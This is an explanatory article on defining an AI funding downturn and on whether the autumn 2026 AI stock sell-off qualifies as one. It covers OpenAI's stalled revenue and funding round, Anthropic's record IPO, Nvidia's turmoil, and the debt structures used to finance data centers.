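# What a fall in AI funding would do to AI labs, their models and the market

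## What counts as an AI funding downturn

An AI funding downturn is a sustained fall in funding for frontier labs and the data centers they use. Frontier labs are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and SpaceX each run a lab inside a much larger business. Building and running these models costs so much that the independent labs have repeatedly raised outside money, and a good part of the world's data center construction depends on the expectation that they will keep doing so.

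People often use "AI funding downturn" more loosely, for a bad month on the stock market or a general loss of faith in AI. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of where the money goes and who supplies it.

### What a lab spends money on

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. All of this uses compute, which means both computing work and the chips that do it. Inference brings in revenue immediately, while research compute, which is used for experiments and training, brings in none until it produces a better model.

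The proportions are clearest at OpenAI. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) itemizes the company's audited accounts for 2025. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion and spent $34 billion. More than half of the spending, $19.2 billion, went to research and development. The company also spent $7.5 billion on serving customers, $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion on administration. About half of all its spending, $17.2 billion, went to one supplier, Microsoft, and most of that counted as research.

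AI labs spend most of their research budget on work other than the final training runs that produce their named models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs behind its released models, including both pretraining and post-training. The rest went to uses such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research. For two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate that final runs took roughly 23% and 12%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they are enough to show that a lab's research spending could fall a long way without its final training runs shrinking, and that its final runs could shrink a lot without its research spending falling.

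Spending on compute is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

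### Who pays

Customers provide a growing share of AI labs' money. Anthropic's share-sale prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than thirteen times the figure a year earlier, and $3.9 billion in cash from operations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The common view that labs lose cash on every sale therefore fits OpenAI in 2025 better than Anthropic in 2026.

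A lab's loss from operations is a much better guide than its net loss to how much outside money it needs to keep going at its present size. Anthropic's net loss for the same half-year was $80.7 billion, but its loss from operations was only $0.7 billion. Of the net loss, $72.4 billion was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, which also reflects a large charge of this kind, and its loss from operations was $20.9 billion.

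Neither company plans to stay at its present size, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Even a lab with positive cash flow can therefore depend on funding, because its commitments are sized for a company several times larger. To meet them, it must either increase its revenue enough or raise more capital.

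Private investors have supplied most of the labs' funding so far. In 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion round, the largest private raise on record, with backing from the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and more than two dozen others (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Some investors, including Nvidia, also sell the labs chips or computing time, so trouble at a lab can reduce its investor's sales, and the lab can be cut off if the investor gets into trouble.

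The labs depend on the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies with profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from the software company Oracle, and from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, younger firms that rent out AI chips they have often bought with debt. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, is by far the largest sum in the AI business. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

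Not all of that capex serves frontier labs. Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute used by the five leading labs at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gives a world total of around 20 million. The two figures may be for slightly different dates, but the labs' share appears to be near a third. A cut in hyperscaler capex would hurt the labs, but what they get would not necessarily fall by the same amount.

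Lenders matter more to AI funding than they used to. Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?*, an analysis for banks, reports that hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in six months, over five times the amount issued in the previous two years. The consulting firm expects another $1 trillion or more of AI debt to come from private credit (investment funds that lend directly to companies).

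The stock market is the newest source of funding for the labs themselves. SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI, listed its shares in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, applying to list on Nasdaq.

### A falling share price is not a funding cut

In that filing, Anthropic told buyers that it would receive none of the proceeds from shares that some existing holders planned to sell in the offering. The same is true of nearly all trading on a stock exchange, where the money passes from one investor to another. A company raises money from its shares only when it issues new ones, which explains most of the difference between share prices and funding.

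A fall in share prices can still cause a funding downturn, but more slowly. Companies raise less money from each new share they sell. Lenders have less equity protecting their loans, so they charge more interest or stop lending. Shareholders who have lost money press executives to spend less. Each of these effects might not happen, particularly at a company that pays for its data centers with advertising or retail profits.

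A funding downturn is different from a bubble, a recession or an AI winter. In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future earnings will justify. A bubble can last for years while investment keeps flowing, and funding can fall without a bubble, for instance because interest rates rise. A recession is a broad fall in a country's economic output, and it could cause a funding downturn or result from one. The economist Jason Furman, whom Oliver Wyman cites, attributes 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in AI infrastructure, so a halt in that investment would quickly show up in the national figures. An AI winter is a long period in which the field loses both funding and interest, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Every AI winter includes a funding downturn, but a downturn can also end within a year.

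### How deep a downturn goes

The depth of a downturn matters more for the labs than its name. Three depths cover the range, illustrated here with the capex of the four large hyperscalers. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024. Reaching roughly $730 billion in 2026 means average growth of about 70% a year.

| Depth | What happens to yearly spending | What it would look like in 2027, after $730 billion in 2026 |
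|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | It still grows, but more slowly | $900 billion |
| Contraction | It falls, by less than half | $600 billion |
| Collapse | It falls by at least half | $365 billion or less |

In the last row, spending falls by half in a year to $365 billion. That would ordinarily count as a collapse, but it would still be more than 40% above what the same four companies spent in 2024. The first row shows that spending can reach a record even as its growth slows. That slowdown may be enough to cause trouble for a lab that has signed contracts on the assumption of 70% growth.

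A funding downturn is when the people with money become less willing or less able to provide it. Spending can also fall for other reasons. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its expected capital spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, even though the money was available.

### Where forecasters draw the line

Forecasters who argue about an AI crash often have different events in mind. The strictest definition in use is a fall of at least 50% in yearly global investment in AI, which is what "collapse" means above. This definition is clear and easy to check once the year is over, but it only covers total investment. Google and Meta could keep the total high while an independent lab ran out of money, and a 30% drop would probably ruin several companies without meeting the definition.

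A second definition adds share prices and a minimum duration. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt (2024) gave a probability of 80% or more that within five years there would be a large reduction in AI investment and a corresponding crash in AI company stocks, both continuing for at least three months. Requiring both conditions excludes a stock crash without a large fall in investment, as well as a fall in investment without a stock crash. The second case could easily arise if hyperscalers cut their capex and shareholders, welcoming the savings, bid the shares up. The three-month minimum is short, and since companies report capex quarterly, a single poor quarter could satisfy the test.

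The weakest sense of "crash" doesn't require anything to fall. Revenue stops tripling every year, and the labs then build their next training systems smaller than planned, so a system that might have cost $150 billion in 2027 or 2028 costs a fraction of that. On the scale above, this is a slowdown. It may hardly count as a crash for an investor, but it may be the most useful of the three definitions for predicting how good the models of 2029 will be, because the size of the training systems affects the quality of the models.

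Fixed thresholds for a downturn can become outdated as the industry grows. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, which describes a bet between two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus, defines a crash as at least two of three things happening by the end of 2026: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 comes in below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's comes in below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue drops below $8.5 billion in any quarter. The industry has outgrown these thresholds. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, about 42 times the bet's threshold for a full year. The company could lose nine tenths of its business and still be well above that threshold. A definition that measures change from the year before avoids this problem.

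Nvidia's share price fell about 60% during 2022, which makes that year a good test of these definitions. Judged by share prices alone, this was an AI crash, yet Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Under the 50% definition, there was correctly no crash, because spending on AI chips did not collapse afterwards. There was also none under Remmelt's definition, because the share price met one of his conditions but investment did not meet the other. The weakest definition is hard to apply to 2022, because labs had hardly any revenue to triple.

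Share prices can crash while investment holds. The usual explanation is that the hyperscalers' main businesses bring in steady money whatever investors think of AI. That explanation was strong in 2022 but is somewhat weaker now, because capex takes a much larger part of the hyperscalers' revenue and more of the building depends on debt. Luck also played a part in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT late that year, and the rush of demand that followed would have rescued almost any chipmaker. The episode shows that a 60% fall in share prices need not become a funding downturn, but the next such fall still could.

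### With and without debt

Debt also separates the two forms of bust that Oliver Wyman describes. In the first, which begins and spreads through shares, investors change their minds about AI, and falling valuations pull down the rest of the market. Households, which held 30% of their wealth in stocks in 2024, feel poorer and spend less, and businesses invest less. This form is modelled on the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq Composite index lost nearly 80% between March 2000 and October 2002 and US unemployment rose to 6.3%. A crash on that scale from valuations at the time of writing would erase about $33 trillion.

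In the second form, borrowing makes the damage worse. Shareholders whose stock halves can't demand the money back from the company, but lenders are owed payments on fixed dates. If a data center's tenant can't pay the rent, the owner may default on its debt. AI debt is concentrated in a few very large deals, and much of it is held by separate legal entities, outside the accounts of the companies that use the buildings. One example is Meta's $27.2 billion data center financing with the investment firm Blue Owl. Oliver Wyman compares this to 2008, when banks discovered they held far more housing risk than their own reports suggested.

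Although the first form starts as a fall "confined to shares", Oliver Wyman expects cutbacks in AI investment to follow there too. After a fall in shares alone, a profitable hyperscaler can choose to keep building, but a neocloud with loans to repay can't if its lenders refuse to renew them, and the labs that rent from it may lose capacity they were counting on. The firm also allows for a milder course, in which valuations deflate without a wider rout and cash-rich companies back part of the debt. It gives the severe cases most of the space because it is writing for banks and urging them to prepare for the worst.

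For the labs, any of these paths could lead to less spending on pretraining, longer gaps between comparable model releases, layoffs, mergers, or exits. An exit here means that a lab stops training frontier models, whether or not the company survives. A single lab could go through several of these in the same downturn. For example, it might shrink its next pretraining run, release the model six months late, lose its best researchers during the delay, and then sell itself to a hyperscaler.

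## Whether the sell-off of autumn 2026 is a funding downturn

The share prices of AI companies fell steeply in autumn 2026, but as of December 4 the industry as a whole was not in a funding downturn. Investors were still putting record sums into AI, but OpenAI was having trouble raising money, and the companies that build and rent out its data centers were losing value fastest.

### How far shares fell

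The start of the sell-off is hard to date. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) puts it in August, but Nvidia's shares kept climbing until October 6. The mood had clearly turned by October 22, when SpaceX and CoreWeave fell sharply on worry about data center spending (Hof, 2026, *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes*). One trigger was Meta's plan to issue new shares to pay for more building. US chip stocks had their worst sell-off since 2020 in the first week of November, according to Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens after worst US chip sell-off since 2020* (2026).

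The fall was worse on November 20, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% to close at 22,618 and Nvidia lost 14%, which left it more than 40% below its October peak (closing figures from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). That day's losses wiped out the Nasdaq's gains for the year (Lichtenberg, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, 2026). On the morning of November 25, the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, was briefly 20% below its record close (Reuters, *Nasdaq sinks about 4% as AI rout, fresh Trump tariffs spook Wall*, 2026). The Composite was down 3.8% before noon that day but recovered most of the loss and closed down 0.6%.

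Shares then recovered part of the loss. The Composite closed at 24,187 on December 4, about 7% above its November 20 level, despite falling 2.4% that day. Chip stocks swung more widely. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) puts the main US chip index at 8,409 on November 20 and 9,627 on December 2. It lost 6.4% on December 4, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). The index had ended 2025 at 7,083, so even on November 20 it was up 19% on the year. Most people who had held chip shares since January were still ahead, although those who bought in October had lost a lot of money.

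### How much of this was about Nvidia

Some of the fall had little to do with whether AI can pay for itself. On November 12, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and Nvidia's shares dropped more than 10% before trading opened (The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026)). Huamani and Madhani's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that he resigned after admitting to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Congress is investigating the affair and the suspected diversion of advanced Nvidia chips to China.

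The board reinstated Huang on November 23. NVIDIA's announcement of the resignation is dated November 12, so Huang was away for 11 days, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (2026) also reports. Deutscher instead dates the resignation to November 17 and calls the gap a two-week hiatus.

Nvidia also has trouble with its accounts. The 14% drop on November 20 followed reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, was examining the company's accounting. On December 4 Nvidia confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, meaning a flaw that could let a large error in the accounts go unnoticed. Senior managers had also failed to disclose relationships as company policy required, according to 每日经济新闻.

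Nvidia's shares rose about 30% on the day Huang returned, which gives a rough idea of how much his absence had lowered their price. They had fallen more than 40%, so this still left them over a fifth below their peak, and his absence can't explain the whole fall. Nvidia's own problems could still explain part of the rest, since the SEC inquiry and the questions about China didn't go away when he came back.

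The better evidence is that AMD and Broadcom, which compete with Nvidia in AI chips, both fell more than 10% on November 20. If investors had lost faith only in Nvidia, its rivals should have held up or even gained. The sell-off had also begun weeks before Huang resigned. So investors had lost confidence in AI spending, and Nvidia's scandal made it worse.

Investors were also reacting to proposed US tariffs on 14 trading partners and to the prospect of higher interest rates, which would make borrowing for data centers more expensive. But general economic worries can't have been the main cause of the fall on December 4. More stocks rose than fell in the S&P 500 that day, even though the index lost 1.5%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The agency says the deeper concern is whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity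 to justify the spending on chips and data centers.

### OpenAI's missed target and smaller round

That concern grew on December 3, when the Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue target. Its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

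News outlets describe the shortfall in two ways that imply different targets. Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026) reports that the company was expecting nearly 20% more than it got, which implies a target of just under $60 billion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, puts the result about 20% below expectations, and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) puts it nearly 20% below target. Both imply a target of around $62 billion. 每日经济新闻 agrees with them, so their version is probably right.

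The Journal's sources largely blame OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, which some early users disliked. This can only be part of the explanation, since revenue was already flat in October, before GPT-6.2 came out in November. The sources also say some customers have stopped increasing their spending. Competition has grown too, with Anthropic winning many business customers and Google's new Neon model taking market share since late November.

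OpenAI replied that its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity, and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. That doubling doesn't contradict the report, which covers the two months after the quarter ended. Advertising and cybersecurity hadn't grown enough by the end of November to lift the total, though they may well grow later.

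Investors had begun to hesitate before the revenue figures came out. In late October OpenAI was reportedly close to completing a $30 billion funding round, meant to last until it first sells shares on a stock exchange, in an initial public offering (IPO) planned for 2027. By the start of December the Financial Times was reporting that the company had cut the round to $20 billion and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, but was still struggling to close the round.

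At that valuation, $20 billion would buy only 1.6% of the company. The difficulty may therefore be the price more than access to money, and OpenAI could perhaps fill the round by accepting a lower valuation. But a low valuation now would make it harder to ask for a high one in 2027.

OpenAI isn't about to run out of cash. Forlini cites a projection that it will burn $45 billion this year, more than it had planned, and a source who says it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last nearly three years at the present rate. That rate will probably rise, though, because OpenAI has been tripling its compute budget and had counted on revenue to cover part of the increase. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, well above the quarterly average in 2025.

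### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic priced its IPO on November 18, during the sell-off and six days after Huang's resignation, and raised more than any company had in an earlier IPO. It sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*).

The offering brought in $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on November 20. (Some reports give $81 billion, which leaves out the extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.) About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and $91.6 billion went to the company. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. In total it received $117.6 billion before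 fees.

More than a fifth of that money, $26 billion, came from the AI labs' own suppliers. They had reasons to invest that ordinary shareholders don't have, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence in AI. The other $91.6 billion is still far more than one would expect from investors who were pulling out of AI.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, fell 8.5% on their second day to about $89, and dropped below the offer price on November 24. They then rose for seven trading days in a row. On December 4 they were trading about 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion, and they closed that day at a record. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. At the December 4 price, Anthropic could raise much more from any new shares it issues.

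### Money for AI startups

Private funding was very strong before the sell-off. AI startups raised over $407 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to *The transformation of venture capital for incumbents, entrants, and aspirants* (Chu, 2026). In the second quarter they received more than 70% of all venture capital. Most of this money went into a few huge deals. Rounds of $100 million or more made up over 87% of US venture dollars in the first half, according to figures Chu cites from the data firm PitchBook. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May was about 16% of the worldwide AI total for the first half.

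So few deals make up the venture funding total that a drop in the second half could easily mislead. Anthropic's November share sale was equal to 29% of everything AI startups raised in the first half, but money from a stock exchange listing doesn't count as venture capital. Venture funding could therefore fall sharply because the largest labs had begun to sell shares to the public. One delayed OpenAI round would also move the total by $20 billion or more. A better sign of a downturn would be smaller labs failing to raise money they had sought. There was little evidence of this in October, when Hof found venture investors still backing young AI companies in the same week that stock market investors were selling.

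### How deep the downturn is so far

Spending data rules out a contraction or a collapse so far. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, up 110% from a year earlier. The memory chip maker Micron has already sold three quarters of what it can make in 2027. Nvidia's figures call for some caution while the SEC examines its accounting, but other suppliers have also reported strong growth. The chip maker Marvell increased its data center revenue by 75% over a similar period.

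These figures mostly reflect decisions that customers made before the worst of the sell-off, so they don't rule out a cut in 2027. Nvidia's forecast covers a slightly later period. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, 12% more than in the last one. Its revenue grew by an average of 19% a quarter over the past year, so the forecast could be an early sign of a slowdown. It could also mean very little, because companies often forecast cautiously and then do better.

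The sell-off does not fully meet any of the definitions that forecasters use. The strictest requires investment to halve, which hasn't happened. Remmelt's requires more than a fall in stocks, and only stocks have fallen. The weakest definition comes closest to fitting because OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing quickly, but OpenAI has not announced any cut to its planned training systems, and Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the whole first half of the year.

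### Choosing between labs

The difference between the two labs suggests that investors may be moving money from one to the other rather than leaving AI. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, calls OpenAI's flat revenue a likely shift in demand rather than a collapse, because Anthropic is still growing well. Such a shift is plausible, since OpenAI missed its target by roughly $12 billion of annualized revenue and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $67 billion annualized. All of the missing business could have gone to Anthropic and made up less than a fifth of its revenue.

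The share prices of December 4 partly fit this reading.

| Company | Its place in the AI business | Change on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents AI chips to OpenAI | −12.2% |
| Oracle | Has a $300 billion data center deal with OpenAI | −9.5% |
| AMD | Makes AI chips | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | Helps Google develop its AI chips | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | Makes AI chips and invests in OpenAI | −7.8% |
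| Microsoft | Was OpenAI's largest supplier in 2025 | More than −3% |
| Amazon | Runs a very large, profitable cloud business | −1.7% |
| Anthropic | Competes with OpenAI | +4.1% |

CoreWeave and Oracle, which have large contracts with OpenAI, lost the most, while Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, gained. Customers switching labs would not easily explain why Broadcom, which helps Google develop chips, fell 7.8%, because the labs they switched to would need more chips. Broadcom's fall suggests that investors also expected less AI spending overall. The split between Anthropic and the rest is very recent. Anthropic fell with everything else on November 20, and its run of gains did not begin until November 25.

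Even a shift from OpenAI to other labs could cause a funding downturn, because OpenAI has promised so much money to other companies. Oracle and CoreWeave are building data centers on the expectation that OpenAI will pay them for years. If it can't, their lenders could lose money and become less willing to finance data centers for anyone, including labs that are doing well. The damage would depend largely on whether Anthropic or Google wanted the capacity that OpenAI could no longer afford, and how much they would pay for it.

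## The argument that funding will fall, and how likely forecasters think it is

People who expect AI funding to fall usually argue something like this:

1. The spending on data centers pays off only if AI revenue grows very fast.
2. Revenue will grow more slowly than that.
3. Investors and lenders won't cover the difference for long.
4. The hyperscalers will then cut their spending rather than carry the losses themselves.

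The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be 24%. The real figure would be higher because they aren't independent. For example, a lab that misses its revenue target also finds it harder to borrow. Funding could also fall for a reason outside the argument, such as a war or a recession.

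### How much revenue the spending needs

A data center has to earn back its cost before its chips become obsolete, plus a return for whoever paid for it. A simple formula gives the revenue this takes:

required yearly revenue = capex × (1 / asset life + required return) ÷ gross margin

If companies spend $600 billion on equipment that lasts five years, they have to recover $120 billion of that cost each year. A 10% return adds $60 billion, which brings the total to $180 billion. If they keep half of their revenue after running costs, they need $360 billion of revenue a year.

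The margin in this formula has to be calculated before subtracting the cost of the chips. Companies usually subtract depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their equipment, before they report a gross margin, so using a reported margin in the formula would count the cost of the chips twice.

The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School suggests that AI data centers may have a useful life of just three to five years. The second row below uses the middle of the four large hyperscalers' capex forecasts for 2026.

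| Capex | Yearly revenue needed, five-year life | Yearly revenue needed, three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $360 billion | $520 billion |
| $730 billion | $438 billion | $633 billion |

These figures are somewhat too high. The formula includes a return on the full original cost every year, even after the owners have recovered some of it. Treating the cost as a loan repaid in equal instalments lowers the second row to $385 billion and $587 billion. The figures are also too high because buildings and power connections last much longer than three years.

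But each row covers only one year's capex, and revenue also has to cover the chips bought in earlier years. The bank UBS, cited by FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, expected hyperscaler capex to grow by 76% in 2026 and 25% in 2027. At those rates, the four companies' capex would rise from about $415 billion in 2025 to $910 billion in 2027. If the purchases last five years, those from 2024 to 2026 require about $840 billion of revenue a year, and adding those from 2027 raises this to about $1.4 trillion. Required revenue would therefore grow by about 65% in a year when capex grew by only 25%.

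OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $117 billion a year at their latest reported rates. That is far less than $840 billion, but they don't have to cover all of it. The leading labs used only about a third of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Hyperscalers also buy equipment for advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers, and when AI makes an advertisement more effective, the extra money isn't counted as AI revenue. The formula is good evidence that AI revenue has to keep growing fast, but it can't show that the spending is a mistake.

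The investor Harris Kupperman did a similar calculation in 2025. Transformer reports that he first thought the industry would need $160 billion a year for at least a decade to break even on that year's capex, and later raised the figure to $320 billion or more because data centers go out of date quickly. The formula gives $249 billion to $360 billion for 2025, so his second estimate is reasonable.

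A reader replied under the article that this was less outlandish than it sounded. AI companies' direct revenue had passed $30 billion a year, and the reader could imagine it rising to $75 billion, then $150 billion, then about $375 billion within five years. Revenue has so far grown faster than that, with OpenAI and Anthropic alone already well past $75 billion. The reader also conceded that separate revenue would be needed to pay for the capex of 2026 and 2027. Earning that separate revenue would be much harder.

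### Whether revenue will fall short

The investment can fail even if revenue grows. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold every year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who spotted the error at the time, told Transformer that traffic was only doubling each year. Even with growth that fast, several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. AI companies could have the same problem. If their revenue grew by 40% in 2027, that would be fast for most industries but still short of the 65% worked out above.

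The best current evidence for a shortfall is OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a sceptical blog post from July, argues more broadly that AI companies had inflated demand by selling below cost and could no longer afford to. This fits OpenAI's 2025 accounts fairly well but fits Anthropic badly, since Anthropic's operations were already bringing in cash by then. The post is more convincing when it mocks SpaceX for forecasting a market of $28.5 trillion, nearly as large as the US economy, although the labs can do very well with a far smaller market.

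In December 2025 Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, predicted a milder problem, in which revenue arrives late. She told investors to expect an "air pocket", a period when capital spending outpaces revenue growth, and said that building enough power supply would take a while (Fortune (2025)). A delay matters more for AI than it did for railways, because a chip that sits unused for a year for lack of electricity may have used up a third of its useful life.

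Revenue growth in 2026 counts against the argument that funding will fall. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $25 billion in February and was about $50 billion in November. Anthropic's went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $67 billion in the third quarter. Their combined revenue more than tripled in under a year, far above the 65% growth that the hyperscalers' spending would require. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) found that demand was also strong at the large cloud companies when Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon reported their results in October. So revenue hasn't fallen short yet for the industry as a whole. But it's much harder to triple from $117 billion than from $34 billion, and OpenAI's performance in the autumn may be an early example of that difficulty.

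### Whether lenders will cover the gap

Lenders have been surprisingly willing to finance data centers based on revenue that a lab doesn't have yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's case. In November 2025, the company announced a $50 billion data center program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the program, and investors had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

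Anthropic didn't borrow this money itself. For the chips, a separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers most of what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom gains from every rack that goes into service, so it has a reason to make this promise, which requires no cash up front.

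The loan comes in three parts, with different protection for the lenders.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B lenders get their money back only after the other lenders do, and they rely on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the racks. They lent $4.5 billion, which shows that some investors will bet directly on a frontier lab. But this is only 13% of the loan, and they charged much more than the other lenders.

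The buildings are financed in a similar way. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply them to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders to one site, Lake Mariner, charge 7.75% interest despite Google's promise, so they evidently still see a fair amount of risk.

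Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028, for several labs including OpenAI.

It's hard to see how they could do that on the same terms. The first loan pays for a little over one gigawatt. Twenty gigawatts would need up to $700 billion for the chips alone, and Broadcom would have to guarantee close to $600 billion of it. Its exposure would shrink as the labs made their payments, and the used chips would have some resale value, but lenders would still have good reason to doubt a guarantee that large. Either other companies would have to share the risk, or more lenders would have to accept terms like those of the B lenders.

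Looking at the same borrowing from the lenders' side, Oliver Wyman cited a JP Morgan estimate in January 2026 that AI data centers, energy projects and suppliers would need more than $6 trillion by 2030. If half of that were debt, the total would exceed everything ever invested in broadband infrastructure. Private credit funds are expected to lend enough for AI to add at least a third to the roughly $3 trillion of loans they already have outstanding.

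The two analyses are compatible because Epoch AI examines whether investors will lend now, while Oliver Wyman examines what happens to those investors if the projects fail. Credit crises typically follow periods of easy lending, so easy borrowing in August 2026 is weak evidence about credit conditions in 2028.

Events since August have hardly weakened Epoch AI's conclusion about Anthropic, given Anthropic's record share sale in November, but they have made that conclusion harder to extend to other labs. Epoch AI expected labs to be able to finance much larger projects if they and their market kept growing, and OpenAI has stopped growing for now. OpenAI has enough cash that even a complete loss of new funding wouldn't stop it immediately, so "for long", in the argument that funding will fall, probably means a few years rather than a few months.

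The autumn also showed where these loans are vulnerable. The lenders are protected by the lab, the supplier and the hardware, and one bad year for AI could weaken all three at once. If demand for AI fell far enough for a lab to stop paying, Broadcom would be losing chip sales at the same time, and used racks would sell for less. The fall in Broadcom's shares doesn't by itself stop the company from keeping its promise to lenders.

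### Circular deals

Broadcom's guarantee is one of many circular deals, in which a supplier funds its own customer or helps it borrow. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which spent much of its money on Microsoft's servers. Nvidia has guaranteed debts of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips.

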